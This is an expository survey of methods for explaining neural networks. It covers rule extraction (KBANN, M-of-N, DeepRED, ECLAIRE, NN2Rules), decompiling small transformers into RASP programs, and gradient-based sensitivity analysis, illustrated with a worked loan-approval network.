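Thrun tried the first approach on a network that had learned how a robot arm with five joints moves. He wanted rules for whether a combination of joint angles would drive the arm into the table. One rule said that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, whatever the other three are doing. It covered 17.1% of all combinations. Completing the description was much harder:

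| Rules extracted | Share of joint combinations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule covers a box with straight sides, so no finite number of boxes can completely fill the space. Ten thousand rules are too many to read, but a few broad ones could still help someone operating the arm. Thrun writes that neural networks "are their own best description", and doubts that every network has a compact and accurate set of rules.

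### Networks built from rules

Thrun's rules link inputs directly to the output, so he doesn't have to name the hidden units. Unit-by-unit extraction needs those names, and Towell and Shavlik obtained them by building networks from rules that people had already written. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* describes their system, KBANN, which turns the facts in the rules into input units, the intermediate conclusions into hidden units and the final conclusions into output units. It sets the starting weights and biases so that the network gives the same answers as the rules.

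KBANN then adds inputs that the rules don't mention and zero-weight connections between neighbouring layers, so that training can correct the rules. It also adds a small random number to every weight to prevent symmetries that could hinder training. Ordinary training on examples then adjusts the weights, and rule extraction turns the trained network back into rules that use the original names.

The main experiments, from 1993, were on recognizing promoters and splice junctions in DNA, which is a string of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. Promoters are short stretches that start the activity of a gene. The promoter data had 53 of them and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. Splice junctions are the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when it makes a protein. For these, Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides.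 About half had no border in the middle, and the rest had either a border from a kept part to a cut part or one from a cut part to a kept part.

The starting rules, taken from biology papers and textbooks, were much too strict. The promoter rules rejected all 106 sequences, so they classified only half correctly.

Towell and Shavlik trained networks on nine tenths of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. In the table, agreement is how closely the extracted rules match the network on the training examples, and test accuracy is measured on sequences not used in training.

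| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the starting rules | 50% | 61% |
| Size of the SUBSET rules | 322 rules, 1,582 conditions | 364 rules, 1,072 conditions |
| Agreement, SUBSET | 87% | 86% |
| Agreement, M-of-N | 99% | 93% |
| Test accuracy, SUBSET | Significantly below the network | Significantly below the network |
| Test accuracy, M-of-N | No significant difference from the network | No significant difference from the network |

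Blasig's comparison in *GDS* puts KBANN's error rate on splice junctions at 6.3%. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, and EITHER, which revises the written rules without using a network. On splice junctions, they were about as accurate as C4.5.

The M-of-N rule sets are far smaller than SUBSET's. The published set for promoters has nine rules, compared with 14 before training, and replaces a network with about 3,000 connections. Under one easily read rule, a binding site is present if at least three of five listed nucleotides match. But five of the nine rules still contain weights, such as 3.8 for each match with one pattern and −3.0 for each match with another. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", and a weighted rule is a simplified version of the unit it came from.

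The rules do reveal something about the biology. Training removed every rule about the twist of the DNA molecule and left only those about the two binding sites. EITHER dropped the same rules, so their loss probably isn't a quirk of the neural network, though it could still reflect the small number of examples.

The M-of-N rules have high overall agreement with the network, but they usually disagree with it when it is wrong. On training examples that the network classified correctly, the rules agreed with it 95% of the time for splice junctions and 98% for promoters. On examples it misclassified, they agreed only 31% and 10% of the time. The rules would therefore often mislead someone trying to find out why the network makes mistakes. This may be partly because two of the six steps reuse the training examples. Elimination keeps what is needed to classify them correctly, and retraining the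 biases pulls the rules towards the right answers, whether or not the network gave them.

This may also explain why the rules sometimes did better than their network. In earlier tests, the M-of-N rules beat the networks on new sequences in both problems. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, in which the networks picked up accidental patterns through many small weights that extraction then removed. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, while the rules stayed about the same and lost their advantage. Rules that correct a network's errors help to classify DNA, but they explain that network less faithfully.

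Starting from written rules carries the risk that the rules are wrong. Towell and Shavlik tested this on the MONK problems, the artificial robot-classification tasks. In the second problem, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of six facts about it are true. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctions of six conditions each, or one rule with two M-of-N parts ("at least 2, but not at least 3"). They gave KBANN 15 deliberately damaged versions of the rule. In seven cases the network couldn't learn its training examples, and in the other eight MofN recovered the correct rule.

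### Making units behave like switches

One objection is that units in ordinary networks don't behave like switches, and their weights don't fall into neat groups. For this reason, Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, accepts that MofN works well only on knowledge-based networks. The usual response is to change the training so that units behave more like switches and their weights fall into neater groups.

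Soft weight-sharing, a training method by Nowlan and Hinton, draws weights into clusters as the network learns. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, used it with MofN to extract rules from networks that hadn't started from written rules. The extracted rules were more accurate on new cases than those from C4.5.

Blasig goes further and penalises any parameter that would make a unit hard to translate. His units use tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Training pushes the weights towards −6, 0 or 6 and the biases towards −3 or 3. If all the inputs are −1 or 1, the weighted inputs add up to a multiple of 6, so the total after adding the bias is at least 3 away from zero. Tanh is then above 0.99 or below −0.99, so the unit is effectively a switch.

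The penalty for a weight w depends on a cut-off, which starts at 1.5:

penalty = |w| if |w| is below the cut-off

penalty = |6 − |w|| otherwise

Small weights therefore shrink towards zero, and large ones settle at 6 or −6. The cut-off falls slowly during training. Blasig strengthens the penalty only while the network's classification error stays low, so that the network learns the task before it has to become readable.

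On splice junctions, this reduced a network with about 5,000 parameters to 61 non-zero weights and three hidden units. The error was 6.75%, compared with 6.77% for an ordinary network. One of the hidden units is on when at least four of the five nucleotides after the possible junction match the pattern GTAXG. X matches any nucleotide, so at least three of the other four must match.

Inputs that are real numbers need another step. To predict whether German interest rates would rise or fall, Blasig added a layer of units that turn each of 14 economic measurements into yes-or-no facts. The network learns the cut-off points along with its other parameters. The resulting rules were short, but the error rate was 25%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. The test set covered only about 45 months, so the difference amounts to two or three predictions.

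These remedies must be applied during training. Thrun objects that designing networks for extraction would exclude most networks already in use. He also objects that it would suppress distributed representations, which are spread over many units and which many researchers credit for networks' ability to handle new cases. Blasig's splice-junction network lost no accuracy, which counts against the second objection on that task. The objection about existing networks still applies, because a network trained to be readable can't explain the decisions of a different one that a bank or hospital already uses.

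## Rules from deep networks and transformers

Most older extraction methods assume a single hidden layer. With more layers, substituting the rules for each layer into the rules for the next multiplies the number of rules. Suppose an output is positive when three hidden units are all on, and each unit has four rules in terms of the layer below. Describing the output in terms of that layer takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, one for each way of choosing a rule for every unit. If each unit's rules have three conditions each, each combined rule has nine. If each condition again has four rules one layer further down, the total is 64 × 4⁹, or almost 17 million. Many combinations repeat or contradict one another, so the real number is smaller, but it can still be far too large to store.

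Errors also accumulate across layers. If the rules for each of three layers are right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

### DeepRED: a decision tree for every layer

In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extended a one-layer method to networks of any depth. They run the training examples through the network, record the activation of every unit, and work backwards from the output:

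1. Train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. The tree consists of tests such as "h1 is above 0.5".
2. For each of these tests, train another tree to predict from the layer below whether the test comes out true. Repeat this until the tests concern the inputs themselves.
3. Substitute the rules from each tree into the rules of the layer above, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

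For the loan network, the first tree needs one test on h1 and one on h2. The tree for the h1 test splits on income and collateral, and the tree for the h2 test splits on default, so substitution gives the same approval rule as before. Since the trees learn their own thresholds, the hidden units don't have to behave like switches.

Rules are harder to extract from larger networks. Zilke and colleagues attempted 141 extractions from five networks, and 65 of them (46%) exceeded the limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, the master's thesis in which Zilke introduced the method, traces all the memory failures to the merging step. The hardest case was a network that distinguishes a handwritten 1 from other digits. It has 784 inputs but only 15 hidden units, in two layers. One run produced 275,104 rules, and time ran out before Zilke could measure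 their fidelity. Another produced a rule set with 120,426 conditions and 94% fidelity. A decision tree trained only on the network's answers achieved about the same fidelity with eight conditions.

DeepRED did much better on XOR with eight inputs, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. From 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, it extracted rules that were also right about the other 106. A decision tree trained on the network's answers did no better than chance on those 106. DeepRED succeeded because the network combines the inputs in pairs and then combines the results, so each stage has only a few cases to learn. For XOR with four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough, because they contain every combination of values at every stage.

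This is a favourable test because the researchers built the XOR network by hand with exactly this structure. The result is also long, with 128 rules of eight conditions each, one rule for every input whose answer is 1. No smaller set of ordinary if-then rules can represent this function.

The form of the rules is also a limitation in other tasks. A single unit with weights of 1 and −1 can test whether one number is larger than another. A decision tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold can only approximate the boundary between the two cases with a staircase, and in the worst case it needs a split for every training example.

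### ECLAIRE: skipping the layers in between

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the repeated substitution. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, treats each hidden layer separately. It first trains a tree to predict the network's final answer directly from that layer's activations, which gives a set of intermediate rules. For each intermediate rule, it then marks every training example as satisfying the whole "if" part or not, and trains a second tree to predict these marks from the inputs. Each branch of the second tree that ends in "satisfied" becomes a final rule. ECLAIRE takes a vote among the final rules from all the layers to produce its answer.

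ECLAIRE is more efficient because it replaces each "if" part as a whole. For an intermediate rule with three conditions, DeepRED finds separate rules for each condition and must combine them in every possible way, whereas ECLAIRE finds one set of rules for all three together. The numbers of rules from different intermediate rules therefore add up instead of multiplying. ECLAIRE's running time grows in proportion to the network's width and number of layers, and at most with the cube of the number of training examples.

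Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED and with a tree trained only on the network's answers. The first task is a version of XOR with ten inputs between 0 and 1, only two of which matter. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle-physics datasets. Each cell of the table gives the fidelity, the number of rules and the running time.

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Tree from the answers only |
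|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s |
| Breast cancer subtype | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s |
| MAGIC | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s |
| 26 letters | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s |

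ECLAIRE has higher fidelity than DeepRED on every task in the table, usually with far fewer rules. DeepRED has fewer rules on MiniBooNE only because the researchers had to stop growing its trees early to finish within six hours. DeepRED's rule counts are also unstable. On XOR, the standard deviation across five splits of the data was about 16,000 rules, well above the average count. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, which magnifies any small change in the trees.

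ECLAIRE's rules are less accurate than the networks they come from. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 91.8% on XOR, from 97.9% to 94.1% on the cancer data and from 86.3% to 84.6% on MAGIC. On letters it fell from 95% to 55.7%, perhaps because with 26 classes very few examples satisfy any one intermediate rule, which makes it hard to train the second tree. The paper gives the network's accuracy on MiniBooNE as 97.9%, which can't be right. The rules agree with the network 94.6% of the time, so they would then have to be correct at least 92.5% of the time, but their reported accuracy is 91.4%.

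On a second breast cancer task, ECLAIRE's rules were right 88.9% of the time, less often than a rule that always predicts the most common tumour type (91.3%).

On the XOR task, ECLAIRE's rules rarely include any of the eight irrelevant inputs, while many of DeepRED's do, so ECLAIRE is better at identifying which inputs the answer depends on. But ECLAIRE produces 87 rules, although the true function needs only four with two conditions each. ECLAIRE uses the network's layers, in any order, as a source of useful labels, but its final rules contain nothing about the hidden units. The rules therefore show which inputs lead to which answer, but not how the network computes the answer.

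### One rule for each linear region

Both methods approximate the network, but exact rules are possible because of how ReLU works. A unit that is off contributes nothing, and a unit that is on passes its total through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is therefore a linear function of the inputs. The loan network has four patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
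| Off | Off | y = −0.5 |
| On | Off | y = 4.2 x1 + 3.8 x2 + 0.2 x3 − 6.3 |
| Off | On | y = 0.3 x1 − 6 x4 + 2.5 |
| On | On | y = 4.5 x1 + 3.8 x2 + 0.2 x3 − 6 x4 − 3.3 |

Here h1 is on when 2.1 x1 + 1.9 x2 + 0.1 x3 is above 2.9, and h2 is on when 2 x4 − 0.1 x1 is above 1. These two boundaries divide the possible applicants into four regions. Each region gives one rule, whose conditions are the region's boundaries and whose conclusion is a formula for y. The rules are exact for fractional scores too. The applicant who scores 0.75 on income and collateral, with no landline and no default, is in the second region, where y = 3.15 + 2.85 − 6.3 = −0.3, which matches the direct calculation.

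The same rules form a decision tree. The first question is whether h1 is on, the second is whether h2 is on, and each leaf has a formula. In a deeper network, the later questions depend on the earlier answers, because the total in a second-layer unit is a different function of the inputs in each region. Every ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this kind, so the claim that neural networks are decision trees is correct. But each question is about a weighted sum of many inputs, rather than a single input as in an ordinary tree, so the questions are no easier to interpret than the units.

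The tree can also double in size with each unit. A single hidden layer of 100 units can divide a space of four inputs into up to 4,087,976 regions. With 100 inputs or more, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A trained network may have far fewer regions, but even a tiny fraction of 10³⁰ is too many to list.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) keeps the exact approach manageable by allowing only categorical inputs, such as a colour that is either red or yellow. For each unit in the first layer, the algorithm lists the combinations of input values that turn the unit on or off, with the unit's formula in each case. For a unit in the next layer, it combines these lists, works out the new formula for each combination, and splits the combination further if the unit could still be either on or off. At the output, it keeps the combinations that lead to a positive answer.

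Combining the lists could again multiply the rules. To prevent this, every rule must fix the inputs in the same order, without skipping any. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so combining two lists of n rules gives at most 2n rules instead of n². However, a single natural rule may split into several. If the order for the loan network is income, collateral, landline, default, a rule can't include the default without also specifying the landline. The approval rule therefore splits in two, one for applicants with a landline and one for those without. If the landline comes last, one rule is enough.

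Lal and Mithal tested the algorithm on networks with six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. On US income data, the exact list has 12,802 rules for the high-income answer alone, far more than the network's 277 parameters but far fewer than the 108,864 possible inputs. On data about whether a car is acceptable to buyers, with 1,728 possible inputs, 182 rules were enough.

### Comparison with TREPAN

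TREPAN builds its decision tree from queries to the network alone. If too few training cases reach a branch, it generates new ones that satisfy the conditions on that branch and uses the network to label them. The user can stop growing the tree at any size.

Lal and Mithal compared their rules with a simplified TREPAN that uses only the existing training cases. They also tried a shortened version of the exact list that omits rules that apply to no training case. The table gives fidelity on all test cases and, in brackets, on the cases the network gets wrong. The exact list scores 100% on both.

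| Data | Exact list | Shortened list | Fidelity, shortened list | Fidelity, simplified TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income | 12,802 rules | 553 rules | 99.2% (98.2%) | 94.9% (85.5%) |
| Contraception | 2,064 rules | 134 rules | 95.9% (93.3%) | 93.6% (90.4%) |
| Nursery admissions | 280 rules | 242 rules | 98.5% (53.1%) | 98.4% (87.5%) |
| Cars | 182 rules | 163 rules | 94.5% (53.8%) | 95.1% (38.5%) |

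The exact list has its greatest advantage on the examples the network gets wrong, where the M-of-N rules for DNA also did badly. The shortened list keeps this advantage on the income data but loses it on the nursery and car data. However, the network makes few errors on those two datasets, so their percentages are based on a small number of cases.

Looking inside the network helps less when the extracted rules are only approximate. On the cancer and physics data, ECLAIRE's fidelity was only 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher than that of a tree trained on the network's answers, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On the letters data, it did worse than the tree. The large gains were on XOR, but that comparison is a little unfair to querying methods because the trees could use only the existing examples. With eight yes-or-no inputs, TREPAN could query all 256 cases almost instantly.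 Using the hidden layers can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to find a pattern, which matters most when there are too many possible inputs to query.

### The difficulty of checking a rule

A rule can have high fidelity on test data and still fail on other inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that checking whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. If a rule is false, a short proof, such as a counterexample, always exists. But nobody knows a method that quickly confirms every true rule on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

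Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a ReLU network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution makes every clause true. The network's output reaches 1 only if the inputs correspond to a solution. The rule "if all the inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking such rules would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and no one has found a method that does so despite decades of research.

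The rule in this proof is very simple, so the difficulty comes from the network. Wurm also proves hardness for networks with binary activations and weights of −1, 0 or 1. But one of those proofs encodes the puzzle in the rule's condition and works with any network, so we learn little from it about whether short rules are hard to check.

Each linear region corresponds to a pattern of units that are on or off. For a given pattern, finding a counterexample only requires solving a set of linear inequalities, which computers do quickly. The search is difficult because there are many patterns to try.

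This result is about the worst case, so checking a given rule on a given network may still be easy. Wurm writes that nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Thrun's interval method did so in the 1990s. Thrun's method avoids the worst-case difficulty by sometimes failing to prove a true rule. NN2Rules avoids it by constructing rules that are correct from the start, though the list may be enormous. ECLAIRE doesn't guarantee that its rules are correct, and its fidelity scores are estimates for inputs similar to the test data. An auditor who needs certainty about rare applicants would have to check each important rule separately.

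Some recent work extracts rules from a substitute network instead. In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to imitate a larger one, mainly so that it can run on cheap hardware. The small network's activation functions have learned shapes, and the researchers derive the rules' conditions from the points where each function switches between rising and falling. Using the rules lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The rules describe the small network, so they explain the larger one only to the extent that the two agree.

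### Turning small transformers into programs

If-then rules about inputs are a poor fit for transformers, because the same word can appear anywhere in a text of any length. A rule such as "if token 7 is *the*" would need a separate copy for every position. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead use short programs in RASP, a programming language whose instructions match the operations of a transformer. One instruction selects earlier positions, another averages the information there, and a third applies a function at each position separately.

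The method first translates the transformer into an equivalent program. Each path that information can take through the layers becomes a variable, written in terms of tokens and positions instead of hidden units. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace each LayerNorm step. Depth is again a problem, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

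They then simplify the program in two stages. In the first, trainable switches similar to those Zhang and Gao used to find circuits remove paths that have little effect on the answer. The algorithm prunes as it builds the program, so it never has to write out all the lines. In the second stage, it tries to replace the remaining functions and tables of numbers with named operations from a library, such as "select positions where the token is the same as the current one". Both programs for the most frequent character shrink to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the one with the highest count.

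Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. For tasks with many outputs, an input counts as a match only if the program and the model agree at every position. They used small models with up to four layers, trained them on sequences of up to 50 tokens, and tested whether each model still worked on sequences of 51 to 150 tokens.

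| Type of task | Models that work on longer inputs | Models that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | Successful on 8 of 8 tasks | Successful on 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Successful on 9 of 14 | Successful on 0 of 3 |

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens has two main steps. First, each position records the token just before it. Then the model finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token, and outputs the token there. After writing C, for example, it finds the A that followed C in the original string, and writes A. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here the algorithm recovered it automatically.

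The bracket program describes strings in which at most four brackets are open at once. It averages over all preceding tokens to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Every string has exactly one start marker, so dividing the other two shares by the start marker's share gives the number of opening and closing brackets. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if the two counts are equal.

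The programs also turn attention into something close to a set of rules. Many selection instructions have a table whose rows and columns are tokens or positions, and each entry determines how strongly one attends to another. Others depend only on the token or position being selected, so they need just a list of numbers. In the sorting program, the entries are largest where the earlier number is slightly above the current one, which gives rules like "if the current number is 9, look for the next number above 9". When there is no larger number, attention spreads almost evenly, and a later step turns this into the signal to stop. Nothing in the library matched that step, so the researchers had to infer its purpose from its inputs and outputs.

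A program has an advantage over the circuits described earlier, which usually apply to one template and one input length. To copy a token, a circuit would need a connection from every position that might hold the right one, whereas a program needs one selection instruction.

Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that models which don't work on longer inputs have no short program inside them. The pattern fits this view, but the method also failed on five models that did work on longer inputs, so a failure doesn't prove that a model has no short program. On the bracket task, the method succeeded on models for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed at depth 3 because the linear replacement for LayerNorm didn't work. It seems unlikely that only the depth-3 model lacked a short program.

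The tests of DeepRED, ECLAIRE and NN2Rules also used small networks. The one with the most hidden units, for MiniBooNE, has 248 in five layers, and the evidence for its rules is their 94.6% agreement with the network on test data. The transformers have at most four layers and represent each token with at most 256 numbers. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe an entire large language model, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that such models may contain readable programs for individual tasks, as the induction heads indicate, but they have not tested this.

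## The gradient as a ranking of inputs

Rules and programs become harder to extract as a network grows, because there are many more combinations to search. Computing a gradient requires no search and takes about as much work as running the network a few times, even with billions of parameters. It gives one number per input, but these numbers only describe how the output responds to small changes in a single case.

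The partial derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output y changes when input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. If ∂y/∂x₂ is 3.8, raising x₂ by 0.01 raises y by about 0.038. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives, one for each input, and sorting them by absolute value ranks the inputs.

### One backward pass

The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative along a path through the network as the product of the rates at each step, and adds up the paths. In a network with one hidden layer, each path from an input to the output goes through one hidden unit and contributes

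(weight from input to unit) × (slope of the unit's activation function) × (weight from unit to output)

The slope of ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For the applicant with a steady income and collateral, (1,1,0,0), the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network forwards. As before, h1 is on and h2 is off.
2. Start at the output, where y changes by 2 for each unit of h1 and by −3 for each unit of h2.
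3. Multiply by the slopes, which gives 2 × 1 = 2 for h1 and −3 × 0 = 0 for h2.
4. Multiply by the weights from the inputs and add. Income gets 2 × 2.1 + 0 × (−0.1) = 4.2, collateral gets 2 × 1.9 = 3.8, the landline gets 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and default gets 0 × 2.0 = 0.

The gradient is therefore (4.2, 3.8, 0.2, 0). A deeper network repeats steps 3 and 4 for each layer. All the inputs share the results of step 3, so one backward pass computes the whole gradient. Estimating it without access to the network's internals would take an extra run for every input, or 120,000 extra runs for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels.

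These are the coefficients in the earlier formula y = 4.2 x1 + 3.8 x2 + 0.2 x3 − 6.3, which holds while h1 is on and h2 is off. In any ReLU network, the gradient lists the coefficients of the linear formula that holds around the input, without the constant. Its predictions of how the output will change are exact until a change in the input switches some unit on or off. With a curved activation function such as the sigmoid, they are only approximate, even for small changes.

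### From choosing inputs to explaining one case

Engineers first used sensitivity analysis, the study of how outputs respond to inputs, to decide which inputs a network could do without. *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis* (Takenaga, Abe and colleagues at Hitachi, 1990) used it to find redundant inputs to an image-recognition network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2023) credits Zurada and colleagues (1994) with defining sensitivity as the partial derivative at each case in a dataset. In 2001, White and Racine added a statistical test for whether an input matters at all.

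*Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey of this early work, contrasts derivatives with measures based on the size of the weights. Olden's method, a later weight-based measure, multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. On the loan network it gives (4.5, 3.8, 0.2, −6) for every applicant, whether the hidden units are on or off, because it leaves out the units' slopes. These values match the gradient only when both hidden units are on, as they are for (1,1,0,1), the applicant with income, collateral and a past default.

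The input-selection methods produced one ranking for a whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, instead proposed using the gradient to explain a single decision. They took the gradient of the probability of a class, and tried the method on several kinds of classifier other than neural networks. When a classifier had to tell handwritten 2s from 8s, the gradient for a 2 highlighted the missing strokes that would make it an 8. Changing images in the direction of the gradient often turned one digit into the other, but some of the 8s never became 2s.

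Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance, so they treated the network as approximately linear around each image and used the gradient in place of the weights. Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three derivatives, and their saliency map shows the largest of the three absolute values for each pixel.

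They tested whether the maps could locate objects, although the network had learned only from class labels. They sampled the object's colours from pixels in the top 5% of a map and the background's from pixels in the bottom 30%. A standard algorithm used these colours to separate the object from its surroundings. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on marked object locations. The strongest derivatives therefore tend to fall on the object, although the colour step also filled in parts of the object that the maps missed.

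Zeiler and Fergus had proposed a similar backward pass, the deconvolutional network, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Simonyan and colleagues show that it differs from the gradient only at ReLU units. The gradient passes a signal back through a unit if the unit was on, while the deconvolutional network passes it back if the signal itself is positive. On the loan network, the signal of 2 at h1 always passes and the signal of −3 at h2 never does, so the result is (4.2, 3.8, 0.2, 0) for all 16 applicants, including those the bank refuses because of a default. In image networks the result depends on the image, because some layers keep only the largest of several neighbouring values and the backward pass sends the signal back to the position that value came from.

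### Sign, size and units

The sign of a derivative gives the direction of an input's effect, and its absolute value gives the strength. At (1,1,0,1), default has the largest entry in absolute value, −6, and the minus sign means that increasing default lowers y. Ranking by absolute value puts default first but doesn't show that it counts against the applicant. *NNVA* (2019), a tool for exploring a simulation of yeast cells with 35 input parameters, squares the derivatives, which gives the same ranking as absolute values and also loses the sign.

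A positive derivative doesn't mean that the input helped produce a high output. Suppose the bank can score collateral from 0 to 1, and an applicant with a steady income scores 0.5. Then y is −0.2 and the bank refuses. The derivative for collateral is 3.8, so more collateral would raise y, but this doesn't mean that the applicant's collateral was a strong point.

The size of a derivative depends on the units of the input. If the bank records collateral as a percentage from 0 to 100, the equivalent weight in h1 is 0.019 instead of 1.9. Every decision stays the same, but collateral's derivative falls from 3.8 to 0.038, below the landline's 0.2. In *NeuralSens*, a guide to their sensitivity analysis software, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) therefore recommend putting all inputs on a common scale first.

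The usual way to put inputs on a common scale is to divide each one by its standard deviation in the data, which multiplies its derivative by that standard deviation. The ranking then also depends on how much each input varies among applicants. If half of all applicants have collateral and 1% have a past default, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1. At (1,1,0,1), the derivative for collateral becomes 1.9 and the one for default becomes −0.6, so default drops below collateral because it is rare. This ranking may be reasonable for describing the bank's customers as a whole, but it would mislead an applicant rejected because of a default. The problem mostly doesn't arise with images, because all pixels have the same scale.

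### Averaging over many cases

To rank inputs for a whole dataset, researchers compute the gradient for every case and summarise the results. The simplest summary is the mean, but positive and negative derivatives can cancel. Pizarroso Gonzalo trained a network on 2,000 cases generated from

Y = X1² − 0.5 X2 + a little noise

with a third input, X3, that has no effect. The table shows the derivatives the network learned.

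| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The derivative of X1² is 2 X1, which is positive for half of the cases and negative for the other half. X1 therefore looks as irrelevant as X3 when inputs are ranked by the mean derivative alone. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared derivative) and the mean absolute value both ignore signs and put X1 first. The derivative with respect to temperature also changes sign in Pizarroso and colleagues' model of electricity demand in Madrid. A warmer day lowers demand in winter, when people need heating, and raises it in summer, when they use air conditioning.

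Pizarroso and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation to describe each relationship. If both are close to 0, the input has no effect. If only the standard deviation is close to 0, the effect is linear, and if the standard deviation is large, the effect is non-linear. The last rule can mislead, because a derivative can also vary when a different input changes. If y = x1 × x2, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which varies from case to case even though y is linear in x1 when x2 is fixed.

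On the loan network, averaging over all 16 applicants gives a sensible order:

| Input | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Collateral | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Landline | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Default | −3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

But the bank's records contain no past defaults. For every applicant without a default, h2 is off and the derivative for default is exactly 0. On those records, default would meet the rule for deleting irrelevant inputs, and without that input the bank would approve defaulters who have income and collateral.

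Even when the data do include the important cases, an average can hide them. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, address this with a family of averages:

M_α = (the mean of |derivative|^α)^(1/α)

M_α is the mean absolute value of the derivative when α = 1 and its root mean square when α = 2, and it approaches the largest absolute value in the data as α grows. Suppose one input has a derivative of 10 in one case out of 100 and 0 in the rest, while another has a derivative of 0.5 in every case. The first input scores 0.1 at α = 1, 1 at α = 2 and 10 in the limit, while the second scores 0.5 throughout. Plotting M_α against α therefore shows which inputs matter a lot in a few places, though only if the data include such places.

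Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 compounds that it had not seen. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations and five protect against them. When the researchers ranked the substructures by mean derivative, nine of the ten harmful ones came near the top, and the protective ones had an average rank of 138. The remaining harmful substructure ranked 81st, probably because very few training compounds contained it.

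A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a compound more likely to cause mutations. Its derivative was positive for almost all non-steroid compounds that contained it, but slightly below 0 for almost all steroids that did. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids, but the overall ranking does not show this exception.

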